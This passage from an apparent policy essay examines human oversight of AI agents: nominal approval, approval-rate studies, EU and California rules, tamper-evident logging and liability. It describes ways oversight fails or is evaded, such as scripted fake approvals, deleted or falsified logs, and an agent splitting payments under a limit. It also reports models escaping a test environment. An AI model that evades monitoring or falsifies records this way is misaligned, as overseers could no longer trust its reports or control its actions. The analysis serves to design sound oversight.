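Suppose the law required the property firm to put its office manager in responsible charge of the invoice agent. She would have no licence to lose. The firm could dismiss her, but it also wants its bills paid quickly. An engineer has more support in a conflict with an employer. North Carolina's professional rules, as summarised in the state transport department's *Ethics Program* (NCDOT, 2026), require engineers to notify regulators as well as their employer when someone overrules their judgment and endangers the public. To give the office manager similar backing, a legislature would have to create a personal licence, or at least a register of supervisors from which an authority could strike her. It would also have to protect her if she refused an instruction.

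She would also need real authority. Gillum complained that he could not direct the fabricator's staff, but this argument failed partly because he could have disclaimed their drawings in writing. The office manager cannot inspect the model or stop the vendor from replacing it. A fair rule would hold her responsible for the payment limit and the confirmations, which she can control, and the vendor responsible for defects in the model.

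The next gap is competence. Applicants for an engineering licence need education, experience and references, and must pass several examinations. Building codes set out what a safe structure must withstand, so investigators could calculate that the Hyatt's connections had 31% of the required capacity. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for an invoice agent. The office manager knows roofers and their prices, which would help her notice a strange invoice but not understand how the model tends to fail. An examination could cover that, though examiners would have to revise it often as the products changed.

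An engineer also has a definite document to seal, whereas the agent produces a stream of payments with no final version. The office manager could approve individual payments, or she could seal the agent's configuration, meaning its model version, tools, instructions and payment limit. NCEES's model rules already require that a digital signature become invalid if any data in the document changes. Applied to a configuration, that rule would have suspended the agent when the consultant raised its limit from $500 to $20,000, until the office manager sealed the new setting. It would force a fresh decision after a change, which nobody did when the Hyatt's rods were changed. But if the office manager sealed the $20,000 limit, the $18,000 payment to the fraudster would still go through.

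The slow pace of engineering work is the hardest feature to reproduce with agents. The engineers at G.C.E. missed the doubled load several times, but they had months to find it. An agent can pay dozens of invoices in a minute. A law that copied Missouri's requirement to supervise each step would in effect ban unattended operation. If the law instead let the office manager review the day's payments every evening, the money would already be gone, and NSPE would not accept a review that late for engineering plans. A workable rule would have to name the decisions that need a person, such as paying an account for the first time, and make the agent wait at those points. The engineering rules offer some precedent, since they reserve engineering decisions for the engineer and let others do the drafting.

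Finally, somebody has to investigate. The commission's decision on the Hyatt ran to 442 pages, and no authority could investigate every misdirected payment that thoroughly, so it would have to look for patterns. If the consultant with forty clients supervised all their agents, and each client's agent sent him 50 payments a day to confirm, he would have about 14 seconds for each payment in an eight-hour day. This would be equivalent to plan stamping, and an inspector could detect it from the number of confirmations alone.

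The board would also need money. Under the *Model Law*, engineering boards fund themselves from fees and other income and receive nothing from the state's general budget. If 5,000 agent supervisors paid $300 a year, the board would have $1.5 million, which would pay for ten investigators at $150,000 each. That might be enough if only the firms with the most money at stake needed a licensed supervisor.

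Much of this already exists where an agent does the work of a licensed profession. An engineer who uses an agent to draw plans has a licence to lose, a building code to apply, a document to seal and a board to answer to. States could extend responsible charge to those agents with fairly small rule changes. Even without a licensing system, the law could require the property firm to name a person who can stop the agent, and to have a seal on the agent's settings that lapses when anyone changes them.

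## How human approval becomes a formality, and how to test it

A reviewer who works eight hours without a break can spend 72 seconds on each action if an agent sends them 400 a day to approve, and 7.2 seconds if it sends 4,000. Suppose it takes five minutes to check a roofer's invoice properly, because the reviewer has to find the quote, compare the account number with the last bill and ask the tenant whether the roof still leaks. One person can then check 96 invoices a day, and 4,000 would take 42 people. A deployer that assigns one person to all 4,000 has in effect accepted that nobody will properly check most of them.

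Nominal approval is sign-off by someone who lacks the time, information or authority to refuse. It resembles plan stamping, in which an engineer seals plans without properly reviewing them. A law that requires sign-off has to distinguish nominal approval from real review, even though a named person clicks "approve" in both cases.

### Why reviewers stop reading

More time does not help a reviewer who lacks information. If the property firm's agent had paused before sending $18,000 to the fraudster, the office manager might have seen only the roofer's name, the sum and two buttons, with nothing to show that the account number was new. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin describes a harder case. A hospital may buy a diagnostic system because it detects patterns in images that people cannot see, and then ask a doctor to verify the result by looking at the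 image.

Habit also weakens review. People tend to trust automated systems too much, even when they have evidence against doing so, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 2016 experiment that Htin recounts, every participant in a simulated fire followed a robot guide that had malfunctioned earlier instead of taking a clearly marked safe exit. Attention also fades when people watch a system that rarely fails. Htin's example is Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, which crashed in 2021 after the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots did not monitor their engine instruments for several minutes.

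Pressure to keep work moving can also make approval a formality. The property firm's staff complained about confirmations until the consultant raised the payment limit to $20,000. At the software company Gusto, constant permission requests from a coding agent were similarly pushing engineers to bypass the checks entirely, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

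Finally, a reviewer may carry the blame for a decision they have little power to change. Htin gives the example of social workers who use software to predict which children are at risk. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child is hurt, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates. Htin calls someone in this position a "liability sponge" and applies the term to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. But the driver was streaming a television show and could have braked, so the case illustrates fading attention better than a lack of power. The office manager would be a clearer example if the firm made her responsible for every payment and told her never to delay one.

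### Robo-signing and the Cigna denials

Two American scandals from before the spread of AI agents show how human approval can become a formality. In many states, a lender that wants a court to order a foreclosure must file an affidavit, a sworn statement by somebody who knows the facts of the loan. In 2010 it emerged that employees of large mortgage companies had been signing thousands of these without reading the files, a practice known as robo-signing. An employee of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month. That left him at most about a minute of working time for each.

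These signers had sworn an oath, a stronger formality than most AI laws would require, but they still did not read what they signed. The oath did help afterwards, because homeowners' lawyers could call a named signer and ask under oath what he had looked at, and his answers undermined the affidavits. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states.

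At the health insurer Cigna, software flagged claims for treatments that the insurer had not approved for the patient's diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials. ProPublica reported in 2023 that the doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, because they could sign denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna replied that the process sped up payment for common tests and took place after treatment, so it did not deny anybody care. But patients could still receive the bill, and a doctor who stopped to read the file would have cost the insurer wages and the money saved by the denial.

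Both employers gained from fast signatures, so time pressure alone does not explain either case. The homeowners and patients who lost out had no say in how many documents each signer received. An agent's deployer is often in the same position as these employers.

### Approval data from a coding agent

Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on its user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before running many of its commands. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier Anthropic figure of 93%. A high approval rate does not prove that users have stopped reading the requests, since most of the commands are probably safe, as Anthropic acknowledges. But a quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users have used that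 mode or told the agent to stop asking about operating system commands.

To find out whether people notice danger, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them, but not what for. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

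The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so real users may be more careful. But people who know they are being evaluated often try harder than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it was announcing that an automatic checker would replace manual approval as the default for most subscribers. The testers' lack of interest in the code is a weaker explanation for the fall from 17% to 5%, unless they lost interest during the session. The fall suggests that a rule requiring more approvals can reduce the attention each one gets.

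The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It missed 116, and the human testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both before a command could run would have blocked 943, or just under 90%, so the human reviewers added almost nothing to the software in this test. They might add more where spotting the mistake takes knowledge of the business. Software can recognise a command that deletes a database, but only somebody at the firm may know that the roofer retired last year.

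Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its permission requests. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a user may reject a plan simply to get a different design. Still, people seem more willing to push back when they have a substantial choice to make. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run for longer without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something looks unusual.

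A legislature could therefore require fewer approvals of larger decisions. But a plan may leave out the detail that matters. The office manager might sensibly approve "pay all overdue invoices" without learning that one of them has a new account number. Interruption is also limited, because a person has time to stop an agent that spends forty minutes writing a program, but not one that makes a transfer in a second. Approving whole tasks could therefore supplement pauses before particular actions, such as a first payment to a new account, but not replace them.

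### Whether weak approval is better than none

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in a 2022 article that requirements for human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies on government algorithms and found that they mostly relied on people for oversight that research suggests people cannot provide. In his view, such policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can promise that a human will have the final say and so adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend. If the tool fails, the agency and its supplier can blame that human. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

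Private deployers can use human oversight in the same way. A bank might raise the payment limit for the property firm's agent from $500 to $20,000 because the firm promised that its office manager would confirm the payments. If she confirms everything, the requirement has increased the possible loss on each payment.

The best reply to Green is that naming an approver still creates evidence and encourages some caution. Robo-signing came to light partly because a court could question the people who had signed. Even poor review may be worth its cost if mistakes are expensive. Suppose a reviewer earns $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and spends 72 seconds on each payment. If one payment in 2,000 would send $18,000 to a fraudster, the expected loss is $9 per payment. A reviewer who stops 13.6% of the frauds saves $1.22 per payment for 72 cents of wages, while one who stops 5% saves only 45 cents.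 Review covers its cost here if the reviewer catches at least 8% of frauds and the firm does not give the agent more freedom because somebody is supposed to be checking it. Green's objection is strongest where firms do give the agent more freedom for that reason.

There are also agents whose work nobody could review in detail. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, testified to the U.S. Senate about this problem on 30 September 2026. METR published the text as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026). According to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026), he warned that the speed and volume of agents' activity often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Secure AI Now's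 *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds that METR knew of no company that strictly required human oversight of its agents' actions, even though these agents often had permissions comparable to those of employees.

If Painter is right, a duty to approve every action would either stop deployers from running such agents or produce thousands of meaningless approvals. A legislature might want to stop deployers from running such agents where they control a power grid. Htin mentions a California proposal that would require human approval before an AI system acts in critical infrastructure. For ordinary office work, it would make more sense to let software screen the actions and send a person only as many as they can examine. The deployer should then have to show how well the screening works, as Green would require for human oversight.

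### Article 26 and California's SB 947

Article 26 of the EU's AI Act addresses the problem of blame without power by requiring the overseers of high-risk systems to have authority as well as competence, training and support. A reviewer whom the firm forbids to delay payments plainly lacks authority. The article does not mention how much time overseers should have or how many decisions each should review. "Support" could include enough colleagues to share the work, but the text published by the European Commission also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, so a deployer could argue that staffing is its own business.

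The article also bars police from making a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the output of an after-the-fact biometric identification system. The word "solely" makes this rule easy to satisfy, since an officer who glances at the match could claim that the decision was not based on the output alone.

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, also uses the word "solely" but adds a second requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated decision system when it disciplines or dismisses an employee. An employer that relies "primarily" on the system's output must also direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot corroborate it, or concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or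 misleading, the employer may not use that output for the decision.

California's "No Robo Bosses Act" lets the human reviewer use either other relevant information, such as personnel files and witness interviews, or the data "collected or used to produce" the system's output. The reviewer therefore has to examine more than the score, but does not need evidence beyond the data used to produce it. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employers' law firm, reads the requirement the same way. TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) overstates the requirement by reporting that the human must provide their own evidence.

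Suppose a warehouse's system recommends dismissing a worker for slow picking, but her scanner was faulty and recorded half her items late. A manager who checks the scanner data will find the same slow times and can confirm the recommendation in good faith. He would discover the fault only if he talked to the worker or watched her for an hour. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have required a human reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", which would probably have meant a check of that kind. The earlier version also covered independent contractors and their "deactivation" by a platform, whereas the final duties protect only employees.

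The final law does make nominal approval riskier for the employer. The employer must tell the employee in writing that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. If no one did, the employer has made a false written statement. The employee can ask for a description of their own data that the system used, which could help the warehouse worker spot the missing items. The burden of proof also shifts to the employer once an enforcer shows that it used a system to make a disciplinary decision. The employer must then prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. However, the clause that triggers this shift refers to "disciplinary or deactivation" decisions and not to dismissals, so an employer might argue that a dismissal for redundancy falls outside it.

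Enforcement may be the bill's weakest part. An earlier version would have let workers sue for damages, according to the amendment record in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). The final bill has no private right of action, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026); the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a proper review takes half an hour of a manager's time at $60 an hour, skipping it saves $30, so the penalty alone deters an employer who considers only money if the chance of being caught exceeds 6%. Enforcers can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would lower that threshold.

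Neither law would require anyone to check the property firm's payments, since Article 26 covers only high-risk uses and SB 947 covers only discipline and dismissal. A rule for payments could combine Article 26's authority requirement with a requirement for corroboration from a source the agent did not use. Before the first payment to a new account, for example, the reviewer would have to call the roofer using the phone number on an earlier bill. Htin discusses a similar way to slow people down, in which judges write out their reasoning before they see a computer's risk score. The office manager could type in the account number from the roofer's last bill before seeing the agent's version, and the software would compare the two. She could not do this out of habit, and she would notice at once if she didn't have the number.

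### Four tests of real review

An inspector can begin with a deployer's refusal rate, but needs to know how often the agent is wrong to interpret it. Suppose an independent check of a sample finds that 2% of an agent's payments are mistaken, while the reviewer refuses 0.1%. Even if every refusal was correct, the reviewer caught at most one mistake in twenty. In general, the share of errors caught cannot exceed the refusal rate divided by the error rate. A deployer could raise its refusal rate by telling reviewers to reject a fixed number of harmless payments and approve them an hour later. The inspector should therefore check whether the refused payments were wrong and what happened to them after the refusal.

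Time per decision is easier to measure, provided that the approval records are reliable. An average of 1.2 seconds is enough to show that approval is a formality, but an average of 7.2 seconds could come from a sensible reviewer who spends longer on unusual payments. At that average, a reviewer who spends four seconds on each of 3,900 routine payments has 132 seconds for each of the 100 that look unusual. The inspector therefore needs to check how the time varies with the risk and whether the reviewer opened the invoice. A rule that set only a minimum time would encourage deployers to game the measure by disabling the approve button for thirty seconds, which lengthens each decision without ensuring that the reviewer examines the payment.

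Planted errors test directly whether reviewers notice mistakes. Airports already insert images of fictional weapons into the X-ray pictures that their screeners check. An inspector could similarly plant invoices with a wrong account number and block the payments whatever the reviewer decides. In Anthropic's study, likewise, approving the dangerous command never caused it to run. A few planted errors are enough to expose the worst reviewers, because someone who catches half of them would miss ten in a row only about once in a thousand times. Distinguishing a good reviewer from a mediocre one would take more errors.

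The deployer could cheat by warning staff that an inspection is coming, assigning its best reviewer that week, or training people to recognise the planted errors. A vendor could also sell software that flags them. To make this harder, the authority should base the errors on mistakes that agents have made, change them often and spread them over several months. It would need the vendor's help to insert them, and the vendor might tip off a valuable customer. Planted errors also take up reviewers' time, so an authority could reserve this test for deployers whose agents have high payment limits.

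The last test is whether reviewers are worse off for refusing. An inspector could compare the steps needed to approve and to refuse. If approving takes one click but refusing takes a written explanation and a manager's consent, the deployer has discouraged refusal. A reviewer who earns a bonus for invoices cleared per hour also loses money by stopping to ring the roofer. At a large company, the inspector could compare the later ratings, shifts and contract renewals of reviewers who refused often with those of their colleagues.

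A deployer can pass this test on paper by removing the bonus and relying on a manager's displeasure instead, or by hiring a contractor that quietly replaces slow reviewers. Private interviews with current and former staff would catch some of this. At a ten-person firm, the office manager may be the only reviewer, with no pattern to find, so the inspector would have to ask her when she last refused a payment and what her boss said.

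## Logs that show whether an agent ran unattended

An inspector can measure how long a reviewer spent on a payment only if there is a record of it. *Governing AI Agents* points out that developers can design agents to automatically record their activities in detail, which human agents do not do. But those records may still omit whether a person reviewed a particular action before it took effect.

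### Five entries from an invoice agent

To show whether an agent ran unattended, a log needs to record the instruction, the proposed action, the permission the agent used, who approved the action and what the approver saw. The record of the proposed action must include every detail that determines the action's effect, such as the account number. The log must also record when the agent proposed the action, when somebody approved it and when it took effect.

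Suppose the property firm had kept its $500 limit, so that the agent needed confirmation for anything larger. An invented log might look like this:

| Entry | Instruction | Proposed action | Permission used | Approver | What the approver saw | Proposed / approved / paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clerk: "pay everything overdue" | $240 to plumber, usual account | Up to $500, no confirmation | None | Nothing | 09:02:10 / none / 09:02:11 |
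| 2 | Same | $1,900 to electrician, usual account | Over $500, with confirmation | Office manager | Invoice, account number, last bill | 09:02:14 / 09:09:40 / 09:09:41 |
| 3 | Same | $18,000 to roofer, new account | Over $500, with confirmation | Office manager | Name and amount | 09:02:20 / 09:09:43 / 09:09:44 |
| 4 | Same | $3,200 to glazier, usual account | Over $500, with confirmation | Office manager | Invoice, account number | 09:02:31 / 11:15:08 / 09:02:32 |
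| 5 | Nightly schedule | $2,700 to cleaners, usual account | Over $500, with confirmation | "Admin" | Not recorded | 02:14:05 / 02:14:05 / 02:14:06 |

The first payment ran unattended, but within the limit. The second has the best evidence of review, because the office manager had seven minutes and the information she needed, though she may have spent most of that time on something else. She approved the third payment three seconds later without seeing the account number, which satisfies a literal sign-off rule but is only nominal approval. The fourth payment left the bank more than two hours before she approved it, so it ran unattended even though her name is in the log. The fifth was approved at two in the morning, in the same second the agent proposed it, from a login that several people may share. Software probably approved it, and an inspector would ask who had the password.

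If the log had recorded only "approved: yes", entries 2 to 5 would look the same.

The approval must also match the action that followed, because an agent could change the account number after the office manager clicks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case where a firm claims that a person approves every external email. The firm's agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the agent's chat window. But the firm's policy requires a separate server to hold a permission that names the recipient, includes a digital fingerprint of the attachment, and was approved by a signed-in person. The server has no such permission for this email, so the firm's claim is false for that month, even if the user meant to approve the email.

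*Guarded Commits* (2026) proposes using the approval record to control the action as well as document it. Before an action takes effect, software compares it with the stored approval and blocks it if the two do not match. This check would have delayed the glazier's payment until 11:15.

### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires much less. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" over its lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation. The article requires logs to identify the people who verified a result only for remote biometric identification, such as face matching. It does not expressly require a log to name the person who let a recruitment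 agent reject an applicant.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough where people and AI share high-risk work, because many serious failures arise from how people delegate and oversee. A regulator could reply that monitoring a system's operation includes monitoring its approvals. Technical standards may settle this, but Zhao notes that in September 2026 the international standard on AI logging was still a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval.

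Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep these logs for at least six months if the logs are under their control. The period must suit the system's purpose, so it may have to be longer, and other laws, particularly on data protection, can change it. Some kinds of harm can take more than six months to discover. A landlord who checks his accounts once a year might discover the roofer's false account number after eight months, when the firm could already have deleted the log entry.

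None of this applies to the invoice agent, because paying invoices is not a high-risk use. A legislature that wanted logs of unattended payments would have to require them separately.

### Who holds the log

When an agent runs on a vendor's service, the vendor can see the agent's inputs and outputs by default but might not keep them, and the firm may see only a summary screen. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports that some suppliers of AI models offered business customers services without logging, to protect their confidential information. Google's version kept logs for 72 hours. A firm that chose such a service could lose the record of what its agent proposed before anyone noticed a fraud, and Article 26(6) would not help if the logs were never under the firm's control. A law on unattended agents could require deployers to use only products whose logs they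 can obtain and keep.

If the firm runs the agent on its own servers, it has the whole log but can also edit it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers build the logging and that deployers configure and protect it. When several agents work together, the operator of the layer that coordinates them would keep their records consistent. In a ten-person firm, the consultant who set up the agent would probably decide which events to log, and the firm might not find out what was missing until after an accident.

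An agent on a private computer is the hardest to check, because its owner can delete all the logs and, if it uses a downloaded model, no model company has a copy. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies renting out computing power could look for large deployments, and that the services an agent uses could keep their own records. Looking for large deployments would miss a single agent on a laptop. The services' records could reveal it, but an agent that operates a website as a person would may leave the same record as a person.

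### Records that the agent does not write

Many logging proposals rely on a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so that a later edit breaks the chain. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends such protection because an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. But a hash chain cannot detect entries that were false when the software wrote them, or events that the software left out.

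*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hash chain exposes false records written by the software that runs an agent. The researchers made one such program omit the model's reply from its record in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others. The hash chain verified all 28 records. Omissions also happen without intent to deceive. In 19 of 28 runs with one company's model, SWE-agent, a widely used program for coding agents, rejected some of the model's replies and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. *Hearsay* also examined sixteen agent frameworks and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself.

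Comparing a record with a second one detected alterations much better than careful reading did. When three people read each record, a majority flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the unaltered ones. Dai and colleagues also kept their own copy of the messages between the program and the model, and checked that copy and the program's record against each other. In their strictest test, this caught 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. But the agents were doing programming tasks without a person approving each step, so the experiment did not test false records of approval.

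Zhao explains why a log written only by the party being inspected can never prove that a person approved everything. Two firms could have identical logs in which every payment has an approval, even though one of them also made an unapproved payment and did not log it. An inspector could not tell the firms apart from their logs alone. But a single payment with no recorded approval is enough to disprove the claim that a person approved everything, provided the list of approvals is complete.

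The property firm's bank already keeps an outside record of its payments. An inspector could compare that record with the log to find payments missing from the log and log entries with no matching payment. Approvals are harder to check, because the bank has no record of who approved a payment. A separate login service could record them, but Zhao's argument depends on the firm being unable to alter the outside record. At a ten-person firm, the owner may have administrator rights to the login service too.

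Detailed logs also expose people's private information. The invoice agent's log could reveal which tenants reported damp and which landlords are short of money. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) proposes keeping action records detailed enough for an audit but otherwise minimal, and showing affected people only the actions that concern them. Chan and colleagues suggest giving investigators statistics or anonymised entries first, and names only if the investigators show a compelling need. The firm could store a fingerprint of each invoice instead of a copy, but this is useful only if someone else has kept the original.

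Storage is a minor cost. If an agent takes 4,000 actions a day and the log keeps a 500-kilobyte image of the approver's screen for each, the images take up about 2 gigabytes a day. Six months of images take up roughly 370 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

### Identifiers that connect the records

An inspector comparing the bank's record with the firm's log has to know which payments came from the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes attaching an identifier to an agent's outputs, for example in the header of each request to a bank. The identifier could link to an "agent card" listing the agent's permissions, its goals and the people or companies responsible for it. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) would give each running instance its own identifier, because two instances of one product can have different users and instructions.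 They think identifiers are most justified for agents that can have a large impact, such as those that make financial transactions or contact real people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds a way to link an agent to a legally recognised person or company without publishing the name, much like the pseudonymous registry that Hadfield and colleagues later described. It also proposes certificates that state how much autonomy an agent may exercise, for example that the property firm's agent needs confirmation above $500.

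A certificate describes what an agent may do, though, and doesn't record what it did. It would still have been accurate when the glazier's payment went out two hours early. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) considered identity schemes too new to judge, and listed cost, existing systems and circumvention as obstacles. Even an imperfect identifier would help an inspector if the bank stored it with each transfer.

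### Electronic logs in American lorries

The United States has made automatic logs compulsory for most lorry drivers. Federal rules limit their working day to 14 hours to reduce accidents caused by fatigue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) cites an estimate that fatigued drivers are involved in up to 20% of bus and large lorry crashes. Paper logbooks were easy to falsify, so from December 2017 most drivers had to use an electronic logging device that connects to the engine. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking explained that the device must track all the vehicle's miles, including "unassigned" driving time, which is not recorded under any driver. An agent's log could similarly list every action that no one approved.

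Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021), in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, studied the effects of the federal rule requiring monitoring devices in lorries. The data covered four million roadside inspections and all federally recordable crashes from January 2017 to September 2018, according to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. The study compared small carriers, which had mostly waited for the rule before installing devices, with eight large carriers that had used them for years. A change that affected all lorries, such as bad weather, should have shown up in both groups.

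The rule improved compliance. Carriers with a single lorry had 43% fewer violations of the hours rules. The researchers wrote in MHL News that the most serious violations fell by about 36% soon after the rule took effect, and by more than 50% once the authorities began enforcing it strictly in April 2018. The devices evidently had more effect when inspectors acted on the records.

But accidents did not fall, though the Department of Transportation had predicted that the rule would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. The University of Arkansas' *Trucking Accidents Up After Electronic Logging Device Mandate, Study Finds* reports that accidents rose by 11.6% among independent owner-operators and by 9% among carriers with two to 20 lorries. The university's other summary says only that small carriers' crashes "may have actually increased", so the evidence that accidents did not fall is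 stronger than the evidence that they rose. A separate study by Elking (2022) also found that the rule did not reduce deaths.

Scott and colleagues think drivers replaced one offence with another. Violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26% among single-lorry carriers, probably because drivers tried to fit the same miles into fewer hours. Stricter policing of dangerous driving could also have raised that number, but it would explain the difference between small and large carriers only if it affected small ones more. The data end nine months after the rule began, so they cannot show whether drivers later adjusted.

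A rule requiring approval logs for agents could have a similar effect. The firm might fill in every approver field while the office manager clicked faster to keep up, or the agent might split an $1,800 payment into four of $450 to stay under the limit. An approval log is also weaker evidence than a device on an engine, because it records only a click, while the device measures driving directly. An authority should therefore count misdirected payments as well as missing approvals.

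Firms can also avoid logging by keeping old equipment. Lorries with engines made before 2000 are exempt from the American rule, and the university's summary suggests studying whether some carriers use them for that reason. The AI Act's exemption for older systems could let deployers do the same.

The lorry devices also reduce drivers' privacy. According to the LPE Project's *Labor Under Many Eyes*, regulators knew that many carriers would comply by buying fuller management systems, which also let employers watch their drivers more closely. The office manager's employer could likewise use the approval times to work out how many invoices she clears in an hour and press her to clear more. A law could forbid employers to rate reviewers by these times while still letting inspectors see them.

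### Traces that others can see

Banks, email services and websites keep records that a deployer cannot edit. If an account posts a comment every ten minutes for three days without a break, no single person could have stayed awake to read all 432 comments before they appeared. The public activity record of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked a software volunteer, is another such record. An inspector can also compare records, for example by checking whether a payment approval logged under the office manager's name was made while she was on a plane.

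These traces are easy to misread. Three people working in shifts could have reviewed the comments, or one person could have approved them all on Friday and scheduled them for the weekend. A deployer can also hide unattended operation by making the agent pause at night. A suspicious pattern is therefore a better reason to request the log than to impose a fine, and an ordinary pattern does not prove that anyone was supervising the agent. If a deployer keeps no log, an authority would have to identify that deployer through such traces or complaints.

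A false approval can look exactly like a true one in the log. If a script clicks "approve" under the office manager's name after a random delay of one to five minutes, the entry will look like the one for the electrician's payment. Requiring her to confirm on her own phone would stop a simple script, but a colleague could still borrow the phone, or she could confirm without reading.

In one of Zhao's examples, a server loses an hour of approval records during a storage migration. Zhao would report the lost log as a fault but would not count that hour's emails as unapproved, because somebody may have approved them. If the fine is $500 for each skipped approval and also $500 for a missing month of logs, a firm with 40 unapproved payments in a month saves $19,500 by deleting that month's logs. The penalty for a missing log should therefore be at least as high as the penalty for skipping every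 approval it could have recorded, with a reduction if the firm can reconstruct the approvals from bank and login records.

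## Strict liability and insurance for those who run agents

A complete log could prove that nobody at the property firm saw the roofer's new account number before the agent sent $18,000 to a fraudster. But the landlord will get his money back only if the liability rule requires someone to repay him and that party can pay.

### From negligence to strict liability

*Panel* (Keith, 2026), a report on a Congressional Internet Caucus discussion of rogue agents, lists what a negligence claim generally requires: a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. One common American test of whether a precaution is reasonable compares its cost with the expected loss it prevents. Suppose the firm pays 100 new accounts a year, a phone call to confirm each one costs $3 in wages, and one new account in 500 belongs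 to a fraudster who would take $18,000. The calls cost $300 a year and, if they catch every fraud, prevent an expected loss of $3,600, so a firm that skips them is careless. A firm that makes the calls but reaches a convincing fraudster has probably done enough, and the landlord bears the loss.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a careless firm from arguing in its defence that the agent chose the payment by itself. The rule covers anyone who developed, modified or used the AI. It is not strict liability, because the claimant must still prove carelessness and causation, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

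AB 316, which bars deployers from arguing that their agent acted autonomously, probably changes few outcomes. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a leading summary of American agency law already treats a computer program as the instrument of whoever uses it, and Air Canada lost with a similar argument in a tribunal that had no such statute. Deployers may still argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, and a good lawyer can recast the barred argument in those terms. It is unclear whether courts will accept this. If they do, deployers of the least predictable agents will have the best defence.

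Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. It is harder to prove than negligence, but a reckless person may go to prison as well as pay damages. Strict liability is the easiest to prove, because the claimant only has to show that the agent caused a harm the law covers.

| Rule | What must be proved against the deployer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Lack of reasonable care that caused the harm | Ordinary tort law |
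| Negligence without the autonomy defence | The same, but the deployer cannot blame the agent's autonomy | California's AB 316 |
| Recklessness offence | Disregard of a known, serious risk | The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, on one reading |
| Strict liability | That the agent caused a covered harm | No general rule for deployers; EU product law comes close for manufacturers |

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

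American hacking law has a gap when an agent does the hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and Dickinson Wright notes that intent is hard to prove against a company that did not know its agent was breaking in. The statute also punishes recklessly caused damage, but only if the defendant gained access intentionally. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered Hugging Face's systems without direct human instruction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats a company's liability under the statute in such a case as an open question.

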